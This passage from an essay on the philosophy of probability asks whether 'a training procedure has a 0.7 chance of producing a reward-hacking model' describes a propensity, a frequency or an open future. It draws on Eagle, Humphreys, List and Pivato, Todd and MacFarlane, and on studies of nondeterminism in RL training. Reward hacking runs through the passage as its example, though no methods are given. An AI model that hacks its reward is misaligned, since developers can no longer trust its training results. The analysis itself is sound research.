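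Even an infinite series doesn't guarantee the right result. By the law of large numbers, the share of hacking models approaches 0.7 with probability 1, but other series remain possible. Eagle describes a kind with no stable frequency. In a training version, one hacking model is followed by one clean model, then two of each, then four of each, and so on. The share of hacking models keeps moving between one half and roughly two thirds forever.

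A defender of propensities can say that the procedure would yield about 70% hacking models *with high probability*. This is true but circular, because it explains probability in terms of propensity and propensity in terms of probability. Rosenthal finds the same circularity in Popper's other explanations. If propensities are causes of different strengths, a stronger cause does not always produce its effect, so "stronger" has to mean that it does so with higher probability. If they are weights attached to possibilities, a greater weight is just a greater probability.

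Eagle also argues that a fixed long-run frequency would make the trials depend on one another. Suppose the procedure had to yield exactly 700 hacking models in 1,000 runs. If the first 100 models all hacked, only 600 of the other 900 could. This argument is good against a finite long run but weaker against an infinite one, because changing any finite number of outcomes does not change the limiting frequency.

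One reply to the circularity objection is to stop trying to define probability. Physicists use many terms that they cannot define by observations alone, and propensity could be another such basic term, which researchers test through frequencies. Rosenthal objects that this leaves the most important facts unexplained, including why propensities obey the mathematical rules of probability and how they account for the frequencies we observe. Eagle compares this reply to explaining why a drug puts people to sleep by saying that it has a "dormitive virtue".

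The comparison is only partly fair to claims about training. We know quite a lot about why some procedures favour reward hacking. For example, a trick spreads more easily when the checker accepts it on many prompts. This explains the tendency in a way that "dormitive virtue" does not explain sleep, but it does not remove the circularity. The calculations start with the probability that the untrained model tries a trick and work out how training changes it, so they derive some probabilities from others without defining probability.

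The objection therefore weakens propensity as a definition of probability more than it weakens the claim that a procedure has a tendency to produce hacking models. Someone can accept that claim and use the number 0.7 without a definition of probability, much as people measured temperature before they knew what it was.

### Humphreys's paradox

Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities cannot be probabilities at all, because causes have a direction and conditional probabilities do not. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin to choose between a flawed checker, with a run probability of 0.7 for hacking models, and a strict one, with a run probability of 0.1. The probability of getting a hacking model is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a hacking model came from the flawed checker:

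0.35 / 0.4 = 0.875

This number is correct. If the developer repeated the whole process many times, about seven in eight hacking models would come from the flawed checker. The procedure with the flawed checker also tends to produce hacking models. But the number does not measure a tendency of a hacking model to have come from that procedure. The model has no such tendency, because the developer chose the checker before the model existed.

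The paradox also has a formal version. In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys uses photons that reach a half-silvered mirror, which transmits some and reflects others, to show that Bayes' theorem is inconsistent with the principle that a later event makes no difference to the propensity of an earlier one. In the training example, the propensity for the coin to select the flawed checker is 0.5. By this principle, it should still be 0.5 given that the model later hacks, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.875. We therefore have to give up either the principle or Bayes' theorem, and few people are willing to give up Bayes' theorem.

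One reply keeps the theorem by interpreting conditional probabilities differently. According to *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, each set-up has its own probability function, and a conditional probability is just a ratio of two probabilities from it. For a die toss, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and this doesn't assume that landing even causes the die to show a two. In the training example, the set-up is the coin toss followed by the run. It has a propensity of 0.35 to produce a hacking model by way of the flawed checker and 0.4 to produce one by either route. The conditional probability of 0.875 is the first divided by the second, and both are propensities of the set-up to produce a later outcome.

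Eagle considers a similar reply and objects that it only redescribes the probability calculus and leaves the word "propensity" with little physical meaning. This objection seems too harsh, at least for training, because the two propensities in the ratio still describe what a physical set-up tends to produce. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that some probabilities are not propensities.

*The propensity theory* (2007) offers another reply. It restates the theory using Judea Pearl's approach to causality, which separates the effect of changing something from what we learn by observing it. Switching to the flawed checker makes hacking more likely, but teaching a clean model to hack doesn't change which checker the developer used in the original training. Observing that a model hacks can still be evidence about the checker.

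Humphreys's paradox is not a problem for the process-level claim, since "this procedure tends to produce hacking models" runs from cause to effect. But it is a reason not to treat every probability in an argument about training as a tendency of something.

### Which objects have the tendency

Several of Eagle's other arguments concern single-case propensities, including one about what has them. A coin toss would not have happened if a nearby machine had crushed the coin first. Whether the machine operates affects the probability of heads, so Eagle sees no natural way to exclude it from the things that have the propensity, although including it seems odd. Similarly, an engineer who could have stopped a training run, but did not, affects the probability that it finishes with a hacking model.

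Defining the procedure in advance helps here, because an engineer then counts as part of the set-up only when applying one of its rules, not when improvising. To some extent we choose which rules to include for convenience, and a different choice would give the propensity a different value. If the propensity belongs to the whole state of the world instead, we have no such choice, which is another reason it is hard to use in claims about procedures.

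Eagle also points out that some outcomes are the creation of a new object. Physics can give a probability that a particle will come into existence, but the particle cannot have a propensity to exist before it does. Likewise, before training, "the next model has a 0.7 tendency to hack" can only describe the set-up that will produce the model, because the model does not exist yet.

### Whether propensities make a difference

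Another of Eagle's arguments is that two worlds could contain the same events but have different single-case propensities. Suppose that in both worlds developers run a procedure ten times and get seven hacking models, but the procedure's propensity to produce a hacking model is 0.7 in one world and 0.4 in the other. No observation could distinguish the two worlds. For philosophers who think, as David Lewis did, that everything depends on the arrangement of particular events, the extra propensity is superfluous. Defenders of single-case propensities mostly reject that view, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

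Propensity theorists still need to explain how evidence can support one value over another. Getting seven hacking models in ten runs has a probability of about 0.27 if the propensity is 0.7 and about 0.04 if it is 0.4, so the result favours 0.7 by roughly six to one. But this reasoning assumes that we should expect events in proportion to their propensities. Eagle argues that propensity theorists have no right to this assumption, because they say propensities and events are logically independent, which makes it unclear why knowing the propensity should tell us what to expect. Lewis called the rule that links chance to reasonable belief the Principal Principle.

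This is probably the most serious of Eagle's objections, because a claim about what a procedure tends to do is useless if it gives no guidance about its runs. A propensity theorist can answer that guiding expectation is part of what we mean by a tendency. Mellor builds this link between tendency and expectation into his account from the start. Rosenthal objects, mainly in discussing Lewis's version of this approach, that it specifies how chances should affect our beliefs without explaining how anything in nature could have that effect. Rival accounts need the same link, though, and some have as much trouble explaining it.

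Eagle does not consider any of the twenty-one arguments conclusive and doubts that anyone could consistently accept all their premises. He uses them to argue that propensity is a poor analysis of the concept of probability. He allows that someone could instead treat propensities as irreducible causal powers, but he thinks this would require too much metaphysics.

### Separating propensities, probabilities and frequencies

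Many of these objections assume that a propensity is a probability. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* calls this assumption the identity thesis and argues that it exposes Gillies's long-run theory to a version of Humphreys's paradox. *Propensities and pragmatism* recommends dropping the thesis and returning to the ideas of Charles Peirce, who wrote about probabilistic dispositions decades before Popper.

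Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, develops this into an account with three parts. A propensity is a physical property of a system that determines which outcomes are possible. A chance function gives each possible outcome a probability. We find frequencies by running the system repeatedly and counting the outcomes. Suárez holds that an account of objective probability needs all three and that none reduces to the others.

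The ten-seed experiment of Jiang and colleagues fits this description well. The physical properties of the set-up, including its prompt and checker, made it possible for a model to hack, collapse or learn almost nothing. The chance function gives the probability of each result, though nobody knows its exact values. The frequencies are the researchers' counts of each result.

The account also explains why the run probability depends on the threshold for calling something a hacking model. Suárez says modellers have to choose which features of a system to represent, and that a different choice can give different possible outcomes with different chances. A stricter threshold would not have changed Jiang and colleagues' set-up, but it might have lowered the chance of a "hacking model".

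Humphreys's paradox loses its main premise if propensities are not probabilities. Suárez's *The Chances of Propensities* proposes labeling each probability function with the propensity that gives rise to it, rather than writing the propensity as a condition inside the function. The flawed checker and the strict checker then have separate functions, and neither function implies that a hacking model has a tendency to have come from a particular checker.

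This also weakens the circularity objection, since Suárez does not claim to define probability in terms of propensity. But it also means the theory explains less. If the propensity only determines that hacking is possible, it cannot make "the run probability is 0.7" true without the chance function, and we may still ask what makes that function the right one. Suárez answers that no philosophical theory will reduce the number to something simpler, and that we understand it best by studying how scientists build and test statistical models.

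### Rival truth-makers

The main alternatives to propensity give different answers about a procedure that nobody has ever run.

| Account | What makes "the run probability is 0.7" true | Can it be true before the first run? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | 70% of the actual runs yield hacking models | No, because there are no results to count |
| Hypothetical frequency | 70% of an endless series of runs would yield hacking models | Only if there is a fact about what runs that never happen would yield |
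| Best system | The best overall summary of the world's history implies 0.7 | Yes, but it may depend on later events |
| Degree of belief | The speaker is 70% confident that a run will yield a hacking model | Yes, but it is then a fact about the speaker |
| Long-run propensity | The procedure has a disposition to yield 70% hacking models | Yes |
| Single-case propensity | Each run would have a tendency of strength 0.7 | Yes, if every run would have the same tendency |

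Even after a few runs, the actual frequency of hacking models is a poor candidate for what a process-level claim is about, though it is good evidence about the procedure. After one run, the frequency is either 0 or 1, and after three it cannot be 0.7. Eagle gives the example of a fair coin that people toss an odd number of times before destroying it. Exactly half of the tosses cannot be heads, so if the coin's probability of heads were its actual frequency of heads, the coin could not have been fair.

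The hypothetical version replaces the missing runs with imaginary ones. Richard Jeffrey objected that if a coin toss is really a matter of chance, there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Likewise, there would be no fact about which models an unused procedure would have produced. A defender can reply that the overall frequency might be definite even if the individual outcomes are not, just as someone on the ballot would have won a cancelled election even if there is no fact about who. But an endless series of runs could have any frequency, so something about the procedure would have to make it 0.7. Calling that feature a disposition brings back the long-run propensity theory.

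On Lewis's best-system account, chances are whatever the best set of laws implies. Many possible sets of laws describe the history of the world, and the best set combines simplicity and informativeness with a good fit to that whole history. A die that nobody throws can have a 1/6 chance of landing on six because the laws that cover other dice cover it too. If general regularities link checkers, starting models and step sizes to reward hacking, they could give a new procedure a run probability in the same way.

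The account has a strange consequence, which Lewis called undermining. If the chance of a hacking model is 0.7 for a large family of procedures, there is a tiny chance that every future run in the family will yield a clean model. If that happened, the best summary of history might no longer include the 0.7 chance, so the truth of today's claim depends partly on what happens later. Eagle counts this as an advantage over single-case propensities, since it keeps chances tied to events that could serve as evidence. But the account won't satisfy anyone who wants a process-level claim to be true now regardless of what happens later.

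Degrees of belief are available before the first run, and they should obey the rules of probability because a person whose degrees of belief break those rules may accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But if "the run probability is 0.7" only reports the speaker's confidence, someone who says 0.2 is not contradicting it. In Popper's example, people who bet on horses look for information about the horses, not about their own beliefs.

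His mixed sequence of dice also shows that a reasonable degree of belief about an outcome can differ from the outcome's probability under the procedure that produced it. If we know that two of the developer's 1,000 runs used the strict checker but not which two, it is reasonable to bet on each run as if its probability of yielding a hacking model were about 0.7, even though we know that the procedure behind two of them has a run probability of 0.1.

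Propensity theories thus come closest to what people seem to mean when they say that an untried procedure tends to produce reward hacking. But an untried procedure may exist only as a written plan. Nothing physical has the tendency yet, and Eagle reasonably asks how an abstract kind of trial could have a physical disposition. The claim makes better sense as a general statement about any set-up that carried out the plan, much as chemists say that a compound nobody has produced would dissolve in water. If such a statement is true now, it is true because of how the parts behave. For a training procedure, the parts include a starting model, a checker and an update rule that developers can already examine.

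A single-case theorist has to add that each run has more than one possible outcome. Giere and Mellor agree that in a deterministic world every single-case propensity would be 0 or 1. That would make 0.7 hard to defend as a single-case propensity, because a program started from the same seed is supposed to give the same result every time.

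## Whether a computer-run training process leaves anything to chance

Training is the execution of a program. If a developer fixes the code, the data, the seed and the exact behaviour of the hardware, each step follows from the one before, and only one model can result. The chance that the run would produce a hacking model was therefore either 0 or 1 from the start. On this objection, a run probability of 0.7 describes only the forecaster's uncertainty.

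Developers can already come close to these conditions. *DASH* (2026) describes training with bit-for-bit identical results as increasingly standard in industry. In *FoldAttention* (2026), three models trained from scratch for 2,000 steps ended up with identical weights, and on a model with a billion weights, each step took within 0.5% of the usual time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports identical training curves from two separate reinforcement learning runs on a language model with eight billion weights.

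### Where the variation comes from

A formula turns the seed into a list of random-looking numbers, so the same seed always gives the same starting weights and data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the effects of varying each in a model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation.

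Reinforcement learning also needs random numbers to draw each word of the model's answers. The standard method can draw different words depending on which other prompts the computer is processing. LMSYS replaced it with one that always draws the same word given the same probabilities and seed.

The remaining source of variation is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

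Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that they process in parallel. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) explains that in some routines, the order in which the GPU combines the parts changes from run to run. In others, the order depends on how many prompts the computer processes at once. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks its most probable word. The number of GPUs can also matter. When LMSYS ran 50 trials of several tests, ordinary software gave as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic version gave the same output in every trial of a given test.

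Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee that an ordinary training run will repeat exactly. Hu, Huang and colleagues warn in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the documentation for the software library verl, that two runs with identical settings can have different reward curves by default. The library's deterministic mode typically slows training by 10–30%, and they recommend leaving it off in production. The mode also doesn't work for models that use external tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary, which changes the order in which requests arrive.

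Variable timing shows that the code and the seed don't determine the result on their own, but they might do so together with other factors. The delays have physical causes too, and in a deterministic world the earlier state of the computers and the network would determine every delay.

### How small differences grow

Rounding differences can matter because training doesn't always smooth out small changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this by copying a network, changing one copy slightly, and training both with all randomness held fixed. In an image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training led the two copies to different solutions. Blending the weights of the two trained networks produced a network that did worse than either, which suggests that the solutions were more than slight variations of each other.

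The networks were already much less sensitive to the same changes 0.5% of the way through training. Pretrained networks were also far more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Despite the paper's title, the gap between the copies did not grow exponentially.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that rounding had a large effect on reinforcement learning, even though such training usually starts from a pretrained model. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, and measured how often it admitted failure after a wrong answer. In six runs with the same seed and data order, they changed only how the software divided each batch of answers into smaller groups for processing. This would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but in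 a check on a single update, two of these divisions produced weight changes that differed by about 2%.

After 300 steps, the six models admitted failure in 18.6% to 84.8% of cases, a range about as wide as that across twenty different seeds. The share of puzzles they solved varied much less, from 32.7% to 46.3%. A likely explanation is that the model produces its own training data. A rounding difference can change a word in one answer, which changes what training reinforces and so affects later answers.

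These results don't transfer directly to reward hacking. Admitting failure did not affect the reward in this experiment, whereas a successful hack earns reward, so training may constrain hacking more tightly. Feng and colleagues found that constraints can make a large difference. Trained models used the phrase "Thanks for the question" between 0% and 90% of the time when nothing in the prompt determined whether they should, but 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly when a marker in the prompt determined it.

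Some outcomes barely depend on the seed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which models learn from answers produced by older versions of themselves. At each of four step sizes, runs with three different seeds collapsed at the same point in training. Someone who knows the procedure can predict such a collapse without knowing the seed.

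The rounding experiment also partly supports the original objection. Although the training was extremely sensitive to small differences, all five repeats matched exactly when Feng and colleagues used the same division into groups and the same type of GPU.

### Chance at a coarser level of description

Popper, Lewis and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer hold that a deterministic world cannot contain real chance, a view called incompatibilism. On this view, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in such a world reflects missing information. One argument starts from Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows that an outcome has a chance of 0.7 should be 70% confident in it, whatever else they know about the past. But in a deterministic world, someone who knew the entire past and the laws of nature could be certain of the outcome. Another argument is that an outcome can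 have a chance only if it is possible given what has happened so far, and a deterministic world has only one possible future.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, accept these links but apply them separately at each level of description. They define a history as a sequence of states and call it deterministic if every initial part of it has only one possible continuation. A coarser description groups many detailed states into one, as "liquid water" covers many arrangements of molecules. Histories that differ from the start in the detailed description can therefore be identical at first in the coarser one and diverge later.

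Suppose a procedure allows ten seeds, numbered 0 to 9, and runs on fully deterministic software. Seeds 0 to 6 produce hacking models and seeds 7 to 9 produce clean ones. In the detailed description, the world is deterministic, because "untrained, with seed 4" has one possible continuation, which ends in a particular hacking model. In the coarse description, the world is indeterministic, because all ten starting states become "untrained", which can continue to either "hacking model" or "clean model".

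List and Pivato conclude that "hacking model" can have a real chance between 0 and 1 at the coarse level. Grouping the states does not determine what that chance is. It is 0.7 if the ten seeds are equally likely, but on their account that weighting would have to come from the laws at the coarse level.

An incompatibilist will answer that the chance is 1 if the seed is 4. List and Pivato call this a category mistake because it combines a detailed fact with a coarse outcome. They can still separate chance from ignorance within the coarse level. Complete information about football up to today would include the result of a recorded match but not of tomorrow's match. Similarly, once a run is over, the coarse history includes whether the model hacks, so 70% confidence that an untested model hacks reflects only ignorance. Before the run, even a complete coarse history leaves both results possible.

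This defence depends on how we build the coarse description. We could keep all ten detailed histories, rather than replace them with two coarse ones, and define "hacking model" as the set of histories with seeds 0 to 6. "Hacking model, given seed 4" then makes sense and has probability 1, so the incompatibilist has made no category mistake. List and Pivato acknowledge that their coarse events match certain sets of detailed histories. Both constructions are mathematically valid, so we need a reason to leave out the seed if we are to prefer theirs.

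It is easier to justify leaving out a coin's microscopic state than a training run's seed, because people don't ordinarily mention the microscopic state when they describe a coin toss. A seed is a number in a settings file, often next to the step size, and engineers can read both. Leaving out the seed makes sense when we want to describe the procedure, but seems arbitrary when we want to know about tomorrow's run. List and Pivato's argument works better for the timing of parallel additions, which an ordinary description of a training run doesn't mention.

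### Chance and settled outcomes

*Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* (Eagle 2019) develops an objection that does not depend on what counts as possible. If an outcome has a chance between 0 and 1, nothing has yet settled whether it will happen. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything that will happen, so deterministic chance is impossible. A coarse description may hide that an outcome is settled, but it can't make the outcome unsettled. In the example with ten seeds, choosing seed 4 settles the result even if we describe the model only as "untrained".

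Eagle nevertheless describes how defenders of deterministic chance could resist the argument. On Lewis's best-system account, the laws of nature depend partly on the future. If part of the future is still unsettled, the laws may be too, and then the past and the laws may not yet settle what will happen. This defence requires a large concession, since it denies that determinism settles the future. Eagle suggests that people with no prior commitment to deterministic chance might do better to give it up.

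Even this solution doesn't help much when the software is deterministic and someone has already chosen the seed. Mathematics determines which weights the program produces from seed 4, so different laws of nature could change only whether the computer ran the program correctly.

### Before the seed, before the run and during the run

How much of the outcome is still undetermined also depends on when someone makes the prediction. Before anyone chooses the seed, the outcome may depend on how they will choose it. If the software takes the seed from a physical source of noise, that choice may involve real chance. But developers often keep the same seed out of habit. The default in verl is 42, so if a developer never changes it, the seed of the next run is already fixed.

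Once the developer has chosen the seed, only faults and human interventions can change the result if the software is deterministic. With ordinary software, rounding and timing can also change it. These influences continue throughout training, but as the run proceeds, less time remains for them to affect the result.

Feng and colleagues measured how much can still change at this stage. They restored the complete training states of four runs at steps 150 and 240, then continued each of the eight states ten times, changing only the random draws used to generate answers. The widest range came from a state at step 150, where the finished models admitted failure in between 11% and 88% of cases. In all four runs, the range was narrower from step 240 than from step 150. But repeating a continuation with the same draws gave the same result, so a wide range of results from one saved state is not evidence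 that the original run could have gone differently.

| Position | Open before the choice of seed | Open between that choice and the run | Open during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilism in a deterministic world | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incompatibilism in an indeterministic world | The outcome, if chance events can affect the seed or the run | Whatever chance events in the hardware, tools or staff can still change | The same, usually with less time to take effect |
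| List and Pivato, with a description that omits the seed | The outcome, at the coarse level | The outcome, at the coarse level | The outcome, until the coarse history rules out one kind of model |
| List and Pivato, with a description that includes the seed | The outcome, if the coarse history leaves the choice of seed open | Nothing on deterministic software; perhaps the outcome if timing matters and the description omits it | The same |
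| The way out that Eagle describes | The outcome, if the choice of seed is unsettled | Faults and interventions, and timing on ordinary software | The same |

### What requires real chance

A claim about how often a training process produces hacking models can be true even if the process involves no real chance. Suppose the seed is a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion possible runs. On deterministic software, each seed leads to exactly one model, so the share of seeds that lead to hacking models is a definite number even if nobody ever runs the program, just as a digit of pi has a definite value before anyone computes it. Jeffrey's objection to hypothetical frequencies therefore doesn't apply here, because there is a fact about what a deterministic program would produce from an unused seed.

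We can use this share as the probability for a run only if it is also stable. If 70% of all seeds lead to hacking models and these seeds are scattered irregularly among the rest, almost any large group of seeds that developers pick without knowing the results will contain about 70% hacking seeds. But if a few favourite seeds account for most actual runs, the share among all 4.3 billion may be a poor guide.

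The share of seeds that give a particular result should also stay about the same after small changes to the computing set-up. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation of a common machine-learning library, warns that the same seed may give different results on another platform or software release. These differences don't affect the claim about the procedure as long as the share changes little.

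If a stable 70% of training runs produce a model that hacks, a forecaster who doesn't know what a particular seed will produce can reasonably be 70% confident that the next model will hack. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out chance, can accept all of this in a deterministic world. According to Eagle, Schaffer counts such probabilities as epistemic, although objective facts inform them.

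Real chance matters for the further claims that the next model's behaviour is open and that a single run has a propensity of 0.7. If a developer has already chosen the seed and uses deterministic software, the next model's behaviour is settled unless a fault or an intervention changes the run, even if that behaviour is completely unknown. Someone who accepts List and Pivato's argument can still call it open at the coarse level, although the full present state of the world settles it.

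When a developer trains a tool-using model on ordinary software, small delays could change which model results. The outcome is fully open only if those delays, or something like them, depend on events that the present state of the world does not determine. Repeating the training can't establish that they do, because runs that differed only through hidden causes would show the same variation.

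## Why a prediction about an untrained model may be neither true nor false yet

Suppose the timing of a developer's computers depends on events that are not yet determined, so that the next training run could produce either a model that hacks its reward or one that doesn't. Before the run, someone says, "The next model will hack its reward." Philosophers call such a prediction a *future contingent* because the event it describes is neither inevitable nor impossible. They have argued since Aristotle about whether future contingents are already true or false when made.

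### The sea battle

Aristotle's example is "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reconstructs his argument. If the sentence is already true, it is settled today that the battle will happen, so the battle is necessary. If it is already false, the battle is impossible. So if *bivalence* holds, meaning that every sentence is either true or false, then nothing is contingent, that is, neither necessary nor impossible. Aristotle thought some events are contingent, and on the usual reading he concluded that the prediction is neither true nor false. He still accepted that there either will or will not be a sea battle.

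Nothing has happened yet that could make it true or false that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. This is different from not knowing whether there was one yesterday, because what happened yesterday already makes the answer yes or no.

Scholars disagree about the usual reading of Aristotle. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* (Williams, 2008) points out that some think Aristotle held that the prediction is either true or false, but that nothing has settled which. Either way, Aristotle allowed that one of two opposite predictions could be more likely than the other without being true yet. Someone who thinks the next model has a 0.7 chance of hacking could likewise say that the prediction that it will hack is more likely than its opposite but not yet true.

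Medieval logicians discussed a related argument. Suppose the next model will hack. Then it was true last week that it would. Nobody can now change what was true last week, so the hack is inevitable. The same reasoning applies if the model will be clean, so whatever happens is inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, the main ways to resist this conclusion are to deny that the model either will hack or will be clean, or to deny that every truth about the past is unchangeable.

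### One training run as a tree

In 1958 Saul Kripke, then 17, wrote to the logician Arthur Prior suggesting that time in an undetermined world has the form of a tree. Each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. Here is a simple tree for one training run, which starts on Monday and ends on Tuesday:

```
Monday --+-- 0.6 -- finds the trick early ---------- hacking model   (history 1)
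         |
         +-- 0.4 -- does not --+-- 0.25 ------------ hacking model   (history 2)
                               |
                               +-- 0.75 ------------ clean model     (history 3)
```

A *history* is one complete path through the tree, including the past that all the paths share. Two of the three histories end in a hacking model, but the histories aren't equally likely, so we can't find the probability of a hacking model by counting them. The probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

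Once we choose a history, we can easily say whether the prediction is true. "The model will hack", said on Monday, is true relative to histories 1 and 2 and false relative to history 3. It is harder to say whether the prediction is true on Monday without choosing a history.

### Is the prediction true on Monday?

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave future contingents a third value, "undetermined". In his logic, joining two undetermined sentences with "or" produces another undetermined sentence. "The model will hack or it will not" is therefore undetermined, although it is true on every history in the tree. Prior showed that changing the rules for "or" would not help. If the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, "the model will hack or it will not" must have the same value as "the model will hack or the model will hack", because the second half of each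 is undetermined.

Richmond Thomason's *supervaluationism* avoids this problem. A sentence is true on Monday if it is true relative to every history that passes through Monday, false if it is false relative to every such history, and otherwise neither. "The model will hack" is then neither true nor false, while "the model will hack or it will not" is true. Oddly, this means an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is.

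The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection, that supervaluationism seems to confuse truth with inevitability. If someone at a racecourse says that a certain horse will win, a friend who has bet on it might reply, "I really hope that's true." The friend hopes that the horse will win, not that the race is already decided. An engineer who hears that the next model will be clean can hope that this is true in the same sense.

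William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, held that one of the possible futures is the actual one, although only God knows which. If the actual future is history 1 or 2, the prediction is already true on Monday. But it is not *determinately* true, because it is false on another history that is still possible. Ockham answered the medieval argument in a similar way. The truth of "It was true last week that the model would hack" depends on what happens on Tuesday, so it is not fixed in the way that last week's weather is, even though the sentence sounds like a statement about last week.

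Modern philosophers call the branch marked as the actual future the *thin red line*. In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, MacFarlane objects that marking one branch gives up the open future. He argues that someone who could see the whole tree from outside would see that only the marked branch continues the present, so the others would not be real possibilities. Defenders can reply that an outcome may be possible even if it will not happen. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what on Monday makes history 1 the actual future rather than history 3.

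Eagle also accepts that a prediction can be true while its outcome is unsettled. On his account, the future will go one particular way, but nothing yet settles which. He argues that if a coin has some chance of landing heads, that is a chance that "the coin will land heads" is true. A possible world in which the toss had no result would be incomplete, so the prediction must be either true or false. By the same reasoning, a 0.7 chance that the model will hack is a 0.7 chance that the prediction that it will is true.

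Patrick Todd denies that there is an actual future. In *Précis of The Open Future*, he takes "will" to mean "on every available future". "The model will hack" is then false on Monday, because the model is clean on history 3. "The model will be clean" is also false, because the model hacks on histories 1 and 2. Todd avoids contradiction with a distinction that most English speakers would have trouble hearing: "it is not the case that the model will hack" is true, but "it will be the case that the model does not hack" is false.

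Bigg and Miller summarise Todd's reason in *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false*. If only present things exist, only the present and the laws of nature could make a prediction true, and in an undetermined world they don't guarantee either outcome. Wasserman (2025) replies in *Todd on the open future* that Todd has not supported his reading of "will". Todd's view also implies that Monday's prediction was false even if the model goes on to hack on Tuesday. Todd admits that this is hard to believe, but he thinks anyone who rejects primitive facts about the future has to accept it or something very similar.

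MacFarlane tries to accommodate two ideas, that nothing on Monday makes the prediction true and that the prediction was right if the model hacks. He makes truth depend on when someone assesses the prediction as well as when someone makes it, and considers only the histories that pass through both moments. On Monday all three histories remain, so the prediction is neither true nor false. On Tuesday, if the model hacks, only history 1 or history 2 remains, and Monday's prediction is true. If the model finds the trick early, someone who assesses the prediction just afterward, during the run, can already call it true, because only history 1 remains.

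The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that this kind of relative truth makes no sense, because speakers would not know what to aim at. MacFarlane compares assertion to a game of rock, paper, scissors with several players, where the same move can beat one opponent and lose to another. He thinks that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it if challenged. If a colleague proves on Monday that the outcome is still unsettled, the forecaster has to withdraw the prediction. On Tuesday the same proof would not count against it, because the forecaster could point to the hacking model.

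| View | "The model will hack", on Monday | "The model will hack or it will be clean", on Monday | Monday's prediction, once the model has hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | Undetermined | Undetermined | It was undetermined |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false | True | It was neither |
| Ockham | True or false, depending on the actual future | True | It was true |
| Todd | False | False | It was false |
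| MacFarlane | Neither, as assessed on Monday | True | It is true, as assessed now |

Todd and Brian Rabern argue against the views of Thomason and MacFarlane, who both accept that if the model hacks on Tuesday, then on Monday it was going to hack. Their argument involves an imagined being who on Monday believes everything that is true and nothing else. If the prediction that the model will hack is not yet true, the being does not believe it. But once the model has hacked, we have to say that on Monday it was going to hack, so the being should have believed the prediction. MacFarlane can reply that such a being is impossible, or that what it believed on Monday is also unsettled until Tuesday. Todd finds both replies implausible.

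### The run probability on the same tree

Suppose someone also says on Monday, "This procedure has a run probability of 0.7 for hacking models." If a run probability is a propensity, this sentence describes a tendency the set-up has on Monday. All three histories share that Monday, with the same starting model, checker and update rule, so the sentence is true relative to all three.

The views that disagree about the prediction agree that, on Monday, the procedure has a run probability of 0.7. For Thomason this is true because it holds on every history, and for Ockham because it holds on the actual one. Todd's reading of "will" doesn't affect it, because it isn't about what will happen. MacFarlane gets the same answer whether he assesses it on Monday or on Tuesday. Even if the run ends in a clean model, it was true on Monday.

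A sentence in the present tense may still be neither true nor false yet. Before the draw, "This is the winning ticket" is true in some possible futures and false in others. Whether this also applies to a claim about the probability of a training run's outcome depends on what a probability is.

Suppose the run probability is just the actual frequency of hacking models across all runs, and a developer will run the procedure exactly ten times. Nine runs have finished, producing seven hacking models and two clean ones. The final frequency will be 0.8 if the tenth model hacks and 0.7 if it is clean. The claim "The run probability is 0.7" is then as open as the prediction about the tenth model, because it is true only if that model is clean.

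The best-system account has a milder version of the problem, because later events could still undermine the 0.7 chance. Eagle adds that the overall frequency could sometimes be settled even when the individual outcomes are not, and then the chance could be settled too.

### The argument in premises

We can now state the argument for treating the two kinds of claim differently.

1. On Monday, the procedure already has a tendency of strength 0.7 to produce a hacking model.
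2. The process-level claim is about that tendency and not about anything that happens later.
3. On Monday, it is open whether the model will hack.
4. A claim about an open outcome has no settled truth value, which means that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

It follows that on Monday the process-level claim is determinately true, while the model-level claim is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

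Many people would like to conclude, more strongly, that the model-level claim is neither true nor false. This requires another premise:

5. A claim that is neither determinately true nor determinately false is neither true nor false.

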